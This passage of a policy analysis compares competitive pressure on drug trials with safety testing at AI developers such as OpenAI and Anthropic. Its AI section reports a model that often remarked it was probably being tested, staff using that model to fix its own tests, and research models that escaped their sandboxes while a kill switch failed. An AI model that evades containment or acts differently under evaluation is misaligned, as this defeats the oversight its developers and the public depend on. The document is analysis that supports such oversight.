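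Heyse and colleagues do not discuss GSK, so it is unclear how much Merck thought about its rival. But neither company could gain much by running a small trial after RotaShield, since regulators, doctors and parents were worried about the same complication. Later competitors have run smaller trials. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, trials of newer rotavirus vaccines have included about 7,000 infants, leaving rare risks to be detected by monitoring after approval.

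### Three companies and a new cancer therapy

In CAR-T therapy, a laboratory genetically modifies a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, to attack the cancer. Doctors return the cells to the patient after a short course of chemotherapy. *Biomarkers of cytokine release syndrome and neurotoxicity related to CAR-T cell therapy* describes Novartis, Kite Pharma and Juno Therapeutics as racing to win the first US approval.

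Juno's leading product in 2016 was JCAR015, a therapy for adults whose acute lymphoblastic leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. The company had told investors that JCAR015 might be the first in its class and that a later product, JCAR017, might be the best. In June 2016, its chief financial officer, Steve Harr, called JCAR015 "our fast-to-market strategy". The quotation appears in *Veljanoski v. Juno Therapeutics, Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2017), a ruling in a shareholder lawsuit.

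Juno hoped to win accelerated approval for JCAR015 in 2017 based on a phase II trial called ROCKET. The trial had no comparison group, and its main analysis needed only 50 patients with clearly active leukaemia. These patients had few alternatives. In an earlier trial, JCAR015 had produced complete remission in 82 percent of patients, but 29 percent had suffered severe damage to the nervous system.

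### Five deaths in the ROCKET trial

In May 2016, a patient in the ROCKET trial died of cerebral oedema, or swelling of the brain. Juno Therapeutics' *Revised Remarks from July 7, 2016 Conference Call* (2016) says that the company, the FDA and the trial's safety board found other factors that might explain the death and saw no need to change the plan. Two more patients died of the same complication in late June. Juno paused the trial after the first of the June deaths, and the FDA imposed a formal hold on 6 July.

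Juno blamed fludarabine, a chemotherapy drug. The trial's protocol had always called for adding it to the first drug, cyclophosphamide, after a certain number of patients. Juno had by then treated just over 20 people, about a third of them with fludarabine, and all three deaths were in that third. If three deaths occurred at random among 21 patients, there would be a 2.6 percent chance that all were in a particular group of seven, so Juno had reason to suspect the drug. But all three patients were also under 25, and Juno's other CAR-T products had not produced a similar cluster with fludarabine.

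Juno proposed to continue without fludarabine at the same dose of T cells. Its executives said that using fludarabine again would require much lower cell doses, but they did not lower the dose as a precaution when dropping the drug. About 14 ROCKET patients had survived treatment without fludarabine, but zero deaths among 14 people is compatible with a true risk of death as high as 19 percent. An earlier trial of about 50 patients, most of whom had not received fludarabine, was more reassuring.

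The FDA let the trial resume on 12 July, six days after imposing the hold. Scientific American called the speed of the review startling. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard medical researcher, wrote in Fox News' *Latest deaths in Juno trial underscore the need for greater transparency* that the hold was unusually short. He added that outsiders could not judge the FDA's work because its reasons were legally a trade secret.

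Juno then treated 12 patients without fludarabine, and two of them died of brain swelling, Clinical Trials Arena reports. Juno stopped the trial in November. Its chief executive, Hans Bishop, said that removing fludarabine had reduced the side effects but that the drug was not the only cause, according to Fortune (2016). *Clinical development of CAR T cells* says the later deaths ruled out the chemotherapy as the cause, but that is too strong. About three of seven patients given fludarabine died of brain swelling, compared with two of about 26 treated without it, so the drug may well have raised the risk.

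A year later, Juno had a fuller explanation. Xconomy's *Juno Dissects ROCKET Deaths, Will Aim Better CAR-T at Leukemia* (2017) reports that the patients who died had unusually high levels of an inflammatory protein, IL-15, before they received the cells, which then multiplied too fast. Juno's chief medical officer, Mark Gilbert, said that the link was weaker in the earlier data and that doctors had no real-time test for such signs. A longer pause might have given the company time to analyse more samples, but with so few patients, that might not have been enough.

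### Did competition matter at Juno?

Juno abandoned JCAR015 in March 2017. Xconomy's *After Trial Deaths, Juno Pivots and Scraps Lead CAR-T Therapy* estimated that the company was at least a year or two behind its competitors. Novartis won the first CAR-T approval that August, and Kite won the second in October. Gilead bought Kite for $11.9 billion. Coming third did not ruin Juno, which Celgene agreed to buy for about $9 billion in January 2018. Juno's JCAR017 won approval in 2021.

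The shareholders alleged that Juno had concealed the first death and misled investors about the cause of the next two because it wanted to win the race. Juno replied that it had honestly stated its opinions. The judge let the case proceed, but a court assumes the allegations are true at that stage, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

Competition clearly influenced Juno's choice of product. JCAR015 used whatever mixture of T cells a patient supplied, while JCAR017 had a fixed ratio of two types, which Gilbert considered safer. Juno put JCAR015, the older product, first because it could reach the market sooner. But Novartis and Kite also used unsorted cells, and neither had a similar cluster of deaths, so the choice was not obviously reckless.

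The evidence that competition affected the decision to resume is weaker. Neither the conference call nor the lawsuit provides direct evidence that Juno chose a short pause because of Novartis or Kite. Juno had a strong commercial reason to hurry, but its patients were also likely to die soon without effective treatment. That medical urgency would have existed without rivals, and it may also explain the FDA's quick decision.

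### How COVID-19 vaccine developers saved time

Dozens of groups began developing COVID-19 vaccines in early 2020. Moderna gave the first dose in its phase I trial in March, and Moderna and Pfizer both began large late-stage trials on 27 July. The FDA authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Vaccine development normally takes years, but most of the time saved did not come from collecting less evidence.

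The companies overlapped steps they would normally take in sequence. They planned large trials while small ones were still running and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments took on much of the financial risk. In July 2020, for example, the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine if the FDA authorised it. If a vaccine failed, the main loss would be money. The overlap also carried some risk for volunteers, because more of them could receive a vaccine before researchers had fully examined the early results.

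The epidemic also shortened the vaccine trials. Each trial compares how many people fall ill in the vaccine and placebo groups, so it needs a certain number of cases. A trial that needs 160 cases will take 16 months if ten volunteers fall ill each month, but only two months if 80 do. The evidence of benefit is about equally strong either way. Pfizer's trial of roughly 44,000 people recorded 8 cases with the vaccine and 162 with placebo, so the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases.

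Safety follow-up cannot be shortened in this way, because a side effect that takes six weeks to appear still takes six weeks during an epidemic. In October 2020, the FDA asked that at least half of the volunteers be followed for at least two months after their last dose before it would consider emergency authorisation. Full approval normally requires at least six months, but two months was a reasonable compromise because most known vaccine side effects appear within about six weeks.

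| Source of the time saved | Evidence given up |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing before the results were known | None |
| Overlapping trial phases | Little, but with more risk to volunteers if an early problem went unnoticed |
| Rapid spread of the virus | None about short-term benefit |
| Two months of follow-up instead of six | Some evidence about late harms and lasting protection |
| Approval before phase III | Most of the evidence about benefit and less common harms |

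### The companies' pledge and the FDA's rule

On 8 September 2020, the chief executives of nine companies promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase III trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The nine were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. Many Americans feared that President Trump would push the FDA to authorise a vaccine before the election in November, and the companies needed people to trust their products.

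The pledge was not legally binding, and it left the required length of follow-up to regulators. The FDA had already said in June that a vaccine should prevent at least 50 percent of cases. The pledge therefore probably explains little of the later restraint, though it made applying early more embarrassing for any company that had signed it.

The two-month rule had a more visible effect. Pfizer's chief executive had hoped for a result in October, but he announced that the company would not apply before the third week of November because it needed the safety data. The leading companies also paused trials when volunteers fell seriously ill, even though delays hurt them in such a close race. AstraZeneca's US trial stopped for more than six weeks, and Johnson & Johnson's stopped for about 11 days.

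Coming second was also less of a disadvantage than usual, because governments had ordered vaccines from several companies and needed more doses than any one of them could make. In the small race model, a high reward for the runner-up like this reduces the temptation to release something unfinished. Merck dropped its two vaccines in January 2021 after disappointing early trials.

The trials still missed some harms. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous type of blood clot in about four people per million. Its main trial vaccinated about 22,000 people, so fewer than 0.1 cases would be expected. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines sometimes caused inflammation of the heart, at a rate of about one in 10,000 among boys aged 16 and 17 after a second Pfizer dose. Running the same trials for a few more months would not have settled either risk. But the companies later lost useful evidence when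 they offered the vaccine to volunteers who had received a placebo, because this left them without a comparison group.

### Sputnik V

Russia approved Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, after trials in 76 people and before phase III had begun. Naming the vaccine after the first satellite presented the approval as a victory in an international race. The state both developed the vaccine, through a research institute, and regulated it, so the body that could have insisted on more evidence also had a reason to want to be first.

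The vaccine may have been a good one. In February 2021, its developers reported that it had prevented 91.6 percent of cases in a phase III trial of about 20,000 people. But other scientists found inconsistencies in the published numbers and could not get the underlying data. Brazil's regulator refused imports that April, citing gaps in the evidence on quality and safety. By the start of July, fewer than a fifth of Russians had received any COVID-19 vaccine, a much smaller share than in the United States, although general mistrust of the authorities may explain much of the low uptake.

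Russia approved the vaccine in August before much of the evidence was available, and gained little time by doing so. Production was slow, so mass vaccination started only in December, at about the same time as in Britain and the United States. The August approval might have brought large health benefits if Russia had been able to vaccinate millions of people straight away.

### How the four races compare

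| Race | Evidence that regulators required | Likely effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Vioxx and Celebrex | Trials with few heart patients before approval, then only a label warning | Selective reporting, but also a large trial that exposed the danger |
| Rotavirus vaccines | A trial large enough to rule out a tenfold increase in one rare harm | No visible weakening of the tests |
| CAR-T | A small trial without a comparison group | Priority for the faster product, and possibly a hasty restart |
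| COVID-19 vaccines | Phase III results and two months of follow-up in the United States, neither in Russia | Great speed with little loss of evidence in the United States, early approval in Russia |

In the two races that went well, rotavirus and the US part of COVID-19, the required evidence was specific and known before any company had its results. Companies could compete by spending more money or running more sites, but not by stopping early. A regulator's power to say no was not enough on its own. The FDA could have kept ROCKET on hold for months, but it chose to lift the hold within a week.

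The kind of patient may matter as much as the rule. Vaccines go to healthy people, so regulators and companies tolerate very little risk, while ROCKET's patients were dying of leukaemia. Vioxx fits this explanation less well, because most of its users had a painful but non-fatal condition and could have taken other drugs. The decisive evidence on Vioxx arrived after approval, when the FDA had less power over Merck and Merck had far more sales to lose.

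## Safety testing at competing AI developers

AI developers leave less of a record of their testing than drug companies do. Their own publications are the best source for release dates and rules, but developers seldom explain in them why a test was short. Staff are more likely to know the reason, though the ones who talk to journalists are often unhappy with their employer. Outside evaluators have less at stake, but they see only what a developer shows them.

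### How long the testers had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) was one of many articles that repeated the story. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) says the Financial Times spoke to eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for the newer models.

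People familiar with the tests blamed competition from Google, Meta and xAI. One tester gave a slightly different reason, saying that OpenAI wanted to release the technology faster because more people wanted it. A company with no rivals would also hurry to meet strong demand. Another person, who had tested GPT-4, said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. A one-week test would probably miss such abilities unless testers have since learned where to look.

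According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A drug company might similarly say that it finished a trial early because more hospitals took part. OpenAI's explanation may be partly right, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automation saves less time when testers have to invent new ways to misuse a model, or when volunteers need weeks to attempt a laboratory task with the model's help.

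Two other complaints were about the quality of the tests. One was that testers often received a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model still in development, though OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models. The other was about fine-tuning, which here means giving a model extra training to find out what a determined misuser could get from it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task after fine-tuning, but its safety report for o3-mini gave no such result for the newer models. Leaving out this test is a little like stopping at a surrogate endpoint, because the unmodified model's score is weaker evidence of the danger people worry about.

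Outside evaluators sometimes disclose how much time they had to test a model. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, has done so for two OpenAI releases. A system card from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives the dates of testing by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour.

| Model | Release | Testing time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Press |
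| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About a week for the final safety tests | Press |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Press |
| o3 | April 2025 | About three weeks for METR | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About four weeks for METR | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 days for Apollo Research | Anthropic |

These figures do not form a trend. The six months for GPT-4 seem to cover all of OpenAI's safety work before release, while most of the later figures are for one group of testers. GPT-4 was also a new generation of model, whereas o3 followed its predecessor by about four months, and a smaller step may need less testing. Comparing GPT-4 with o3 therefore has the same weakness as comparing drugs approved before and after the 1992 user-fee law, because too much else had changed. OpenAI says it gives outside testers access to early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards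 and sometimes the model's written reasoning, but this access is much less useful if it comes a few days before the launch.

The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the final tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date, which fell a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's alignment research, resigned the month of the launch and said that safety had taken a back seat to products. Windows Central treated the 2025 report as support for that complaint.

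The Claude Opus 4.6 case is more informative because the evidence comes from the developer. Apollo received its first version of the model on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. The model often remarked that it was probably in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act outside one. Apollo thought better experiments would take a long time and declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one. Anthropic also acknowledges in the system card that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to fix problems in the model's own tests, which could have let a misaligned model influence the results.

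OpenAI released a competing coding model on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6. That is consistent with rivalry causing the time pressure, but a company can also be short of time because it has promised customers a launch date. The system card mentions the time pressure but doesn't give its cause.

### Rules that mention rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework in the same month as the Financial Times report. It said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm what the rival had done, and it would announce any adjustment publicly. It would make the adjustment only if it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

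A reasonable argument for such a clause is that withholding dangerous help protects the public less once people can get the same help from a rival's model. But if several developers reason this way, each may weaken its safeguards in response to the others. Suppose one company's safeguards block 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50 percent. The first company could lower its figure to 60 percent and still be more protective than the rival. A third company could then lower its figure too, giving misusers more models to choose from. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition holds.

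Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. These clauses are good evidence that developers expect rivalry to affect their safeguards, though a company can have such a clause for years without using it.

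Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, in the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, who works for an AI policy group, says the new version abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

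Competitors were at least part of the reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that month that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the clearest case of a developer naming rivalry as a reason to weaken a safety rule. But the rule concerned stopping development, not how carefully to test. The same revision also committed Anthropic to publishing regular reports on its models' risks, which gave outsiders more information.

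Amodei argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays among the leaders. Mowshowitz reprints a reply in which Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top". Amodei also listed decisions that cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological weapons and a delay to a model called Mythos. If the argument is right, keeping up with rivals serves safety. But the argument also gives Anthropic a safety reason to accept risks it would otherwise avoid, and outsiders can't easily tell when that reason no longer holds.

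Not every relaxation of safety testing is a response to rivals. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company said it would address these harms through its rules for users. That reduces what it has to test before release, but there is no good evidence that a competitor prompted the change.

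Who applies the rules may matter more than how they are worded. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and top management can accept or reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The managers who make these decisions are also responsible for keeping up with competitors, whereas a drug company has to convince an outside regulator, the FDA. In a document about its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still calls this framework the foundation of its approach.

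### Late and missing system cards

Companies can also save time by publishing their test results late, as many drug companies do. Several developers did this in 2025.

| Model | Release | System card or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February, 23 days later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April, about three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
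| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August, six weeks later |

Google said that the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that the company had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need its own system card because it was not one of the most capable, or "frontier", models. Either explanation may be true, since a company can finish its tests and publish the results later. But outsiders could not check the results before the public started using the models.

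The release of OpenAI's deep research tool is the one most directly linked to a rival. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came surprisingly close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. Deep research came out six days after that, at first only for customers on the most expensive plan. OpenAI published the system card later, when it opened the tool to more subscribers.

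This resembles Kao's finding that drug companies became slower to report their results when a rival won approval. It is only one case, though, and Altman did not say which releases had moved. Even if deep research was one of them, OpenAI may have brought it forward by skipping product work while still completing all the safety tests it had planned.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Rivalry does not always prevail over caution. OpenAI, a leading developer, stopped work twice in 2026 while its competitors carried on. On 18 August, it paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety work.

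OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model at the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards.

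Astra was on sale by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. That was at most 24 days after the August post. OpenAI had started its assessment earlier and may have built the new safeguards in time. Still, the pause did not delay for long the product that had partly prompted it.

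The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model had found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. This time the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. That is plausible, since even two weeks matter when rivals release models every few months. But a pause in training also frees computing power for customers, which OpenAI needed. Siddiqui reports that the company had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. There is no sign that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the freed computing power may have made the disadvantage smaller than it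 looked.

The pauses show that a developer in a close race can stop after something has gone visibly wrong, as AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson did when volunteers in their COVID-19 vaccine trials fell ill. They are weak evidence about whether a developer will keep testing when nothing has gone wrong and a rival is about to launch, which takes more restraint.

OpenAI has also argued that developers who hold back alone can fall behind, and Altman discussed a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September. These statements support the idea that rivalry limits caution. They also help OpenAI, because a company that has already slowed down benefits from rules that slow its competitors.

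### OpenAI's new review steps

After the second pause, OpenAI changed how it supervises models before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. The most capable models no longer have live internet access during training, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

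These stages are a little like the phases of drug trials. The review before staff use matters because a model that can break out of its test environment can do harm long before anyone sells it. Unlike the FDA's phases, though, these stages are OpenAI's own, and it can change them.

OpenAI also wants staff to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that some documentation of this kind should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as a goal the company has not yet reached, partly because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A written case could make rushed testing easier to detect later, since it would record which tests the company considered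 necessary and which it had finished.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, though it can require them to remove a few categories of information, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

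Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, both of which have less access than METR.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope, and the protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and private discussions with employees. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

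The similar timing could mean that developers also compete to look trustworthy, as Amodei's race to the top predicts. A simpler explanation is that in September both companies had signed the White House accord, which provides for outside audits. The incidents of August and September had also increased the demand for independent checks. With two announcements and several shared causes, we cannot tell how much each company was responding to the other.

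Embedded evaluators could learn a lot about testing under pressure because they can notice when managers cancel a test or move a deadline, which an outsider with a week's access to a checkpoint cannot. But they have no power to stop a release. Banks take an examiner's criticism seriously because a regulator can act on it, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

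METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it had this access. In one section of a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that models automating AI research posed little risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic revised the report, and METR published an updated review. An outside group with no legal power had therefore improved the argument, but only after Anthropic had released the models.

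In August, Anthropic published its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to 15 July, including some it had not released. The report raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

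The reason for the agreement matters as much as the rating. A weak drug may do no harm even if its trials were poor, but the same trials would not justify selling a stronger one. If Anthropic's models are safe because their abilities are limited, the safety margin will shrink as they improve, and testing will have to get better just to keep the risk from rising. Competition makes that harder because it pushes developers to improve their models' abilities quickly.

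Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

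METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review published in November, used much more non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to do this, but it makes successive reports harder to compare.

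The August report also disclosed a lapse in one of Anthropic's safeguards, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors for 11 months, until April 2026. A company in a hurry might overlook this, but so might any company with complicated systems. Haste could also explain the weak arguments that METR found, but nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment with confidence, and a developer with no competitors would face that problem too.

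### The resignations of autumn 2026

Staff can sometimes report a motive that does not appear in any document. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, but judged the company's current models low-risk.

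By early October, David Robinson had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to the news site Digital Market Reports. Robinson's criticism is more valuable than a general warning from someone in another role because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and was well placed to know which tests the company had shortened or left out.

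But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Those who think the testing is good enough have less reason to speak, and they may also own shares that make them reluctant to criticise. A broken culture can also result from fast growth or poor management rather than rivalry. OpenAI's reply is hard to judge too, although the August and September pauses support the claim that the company sometimes slows down. More specific testimony would help, such as which test the managers cancelled, when they did so and what they had just learned about a competitor.

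### What experts believe

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

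The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical and affordable countermeasures, the estimate fell to 7 percent, one of the largest drops for any risk.

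The experts rated competition that was defined as increasing the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems", so their ratings cannot be used to test whether rivalry weakens safety work. An expert who doubted that competition has this effect could give a low rating, but the experts were not asked about the effect separately. The definition also included rivalry between states, so the 16.6 percent is not an estimate for companies alone.

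The experts chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, and people who study a danger tend to find it serious. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. When each expert picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. The drop to 7 percent may mean the experts consider the problem relatively easy to reduce, but high estimates also have more room to fall.

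*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares documents and public statements from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong argues that a company under competitive pressure can keep its ethics teams and review procedures while they lose influence over decisions. For example, shorter development cycles leave less time for safety checks, so a review can become a formality.

The account is plausible and fits the Apollo case, in which the outside check took place but produced no assessment. But all four companies face strong competition, and the study includes no similar company that faces less, so it cannot show that competition weakened their oversight. Frimpong does not claim to measure causes.

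### Data for a better study

A study of AI developers like those of drug companies would need a record for every major release, made at the time:

- the date on which a nearly final model was ready for testing, and the date of release
- the tests that staff had planned, and the ones they completed
- the hours of work and computing power spent on each test
- when each outside evaluator got access, and to which version
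- when managers learned of a rival's coming launch

The last item would help distinguish rivalry from other reasons for haste. Rivalry would be a likely cause if a company cancelled tests a week after hearing about a rival's launch, but probably not if it had planned a short test months earlier.

The rival's launch would also have to be a surprise, as the breakthrough designations for drugs were. DeepSeek's launch of R1 would qualify, since the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent in a day as investors reacted to it.

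A comparison group is harder to find among AI developers than among drug companies. A new heart drug puts little pressure on companies developing drugs for skin diseases, but nearly all general-purpose AI models compete with one another. The best substitute may be to compare products that a rival's launch affects to different degrees. A surprising new coding model should put more pressure on a rival's coding model than on its speech or video model, even if the same company tests all of them.

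The number of releases is another limit. Suppose that developers test a model for 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 15 days, and that a rival's surprise launch shortens the test by d days. Each group would need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / d²

releases for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If four developers each release six major models a year, the study would take this long:

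| Effect of a rival's launch | Releases needed in total | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days shorter | 32 | 16 months |
| 7 days shorter | 144 | 6 years |

The inputs are invented, and the detection times are optimistic because they assume that half of all releases follow a surprise. Releases from the same company also resemble one another, so each adds less information than the formula assumes. A large effect would still be detectable fairly soon, unlike an effect on drug withdrawals.

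Testing time alone would be a poor measure of quality, for the reasons OpenAI gave in its reply to the Financial Times. Hill and Stein avoided this problem because the protein archive checks every structure in the same way. For AI, an independent group could retest each model after release, with the same tools and effort, and count the dangerous abilities that the developer's system card missed. These would be like the warnings added to a drug's label after approval. If models released soon after a rival's surprise launch had more missed abilities, that would be much stronger evidence that racing degrades testing than a short testing period is.

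One outside group, METR, has already collected information from four competing developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR now also has staff or assessors working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If they recorded planned and completed tests in the same format at each company, they could publish pooled results without revealing any company's launch plans.

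## Which findings carry over from drugs to AI

Rivalry harms the public only if a developer can cut its tests and those tests would have prevented some harm. In the United States, drugs and AI models differ on both points, as this comparison indicates.

| | New drug | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse release | The FDA | The developer's own managers |
| What sets the length of testing | Mostly how fast a disease or side effect develops | Mostly the developer |
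| Who suffers the harm | Mainly people who took the drug | Often people who never used the model |
| How a dangerous product leaves the market | The company withdraws it from pharmacies | The developer switches it off, unless people have downloaded it |
| Time on the market | Often more than a decade | Often less than a year |

The most important difference is probably that drug regulators can refuse to approve a product. A drug company that cuts a trial too far may lose approval, so it has a reason for restraint even in a close race. US developers don't need such approval to release an AI model, so competition can weaken their tests more.

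### Testing time and product life

A drug company can recruit more hospitals, but it can't make a side effect that takes a year appear in a month. AI developers can run many automated tests at once, so they can often do more testing by spending more money instead of more time. That should make rivalry less damaging, because a careful developer gives up less of its lead. But biology also limits how much a drug company can rush its testing, and nothing similar stops an AI developer from cutting a month of testing to a week. Tests that depend on people, such as studies with volunteers, are likely to suffer most.

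AI rivals are also much closer together than drug rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The second drug in a class typically arrives two or three years after the first. In the small race model, only the ratio of testing time to the gap between rivals matters. If AI tests took a tenth as long as drug trials and AI rivals were ten times as close, both kinds of developer would settle for the same quality. So quick testing alone is no reason to expect AI developers to test more thoroughly.

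A short product life makes each month on the market more valuable. Suppose a company can sell a drug for 12 years, while an AI developer replaces its model after six months. An extra month of testing takes up less than 1 percent of the drug's selling time but 17 percent of the AI model's, if the next model still arrives on schedule. The AI developer would feel this pressure to shorten testing even without a rival.

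An AI developer that comes second may have another chance to lead within months. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI companies may be in a race with no finishing line, and that later entrants sometimes do better than the first. If customers switch easily, a developer may lose little from one late launch. It is unclear whether the chance to catch up outweighs the loss of a month of sales.

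### Tests that miss the danger

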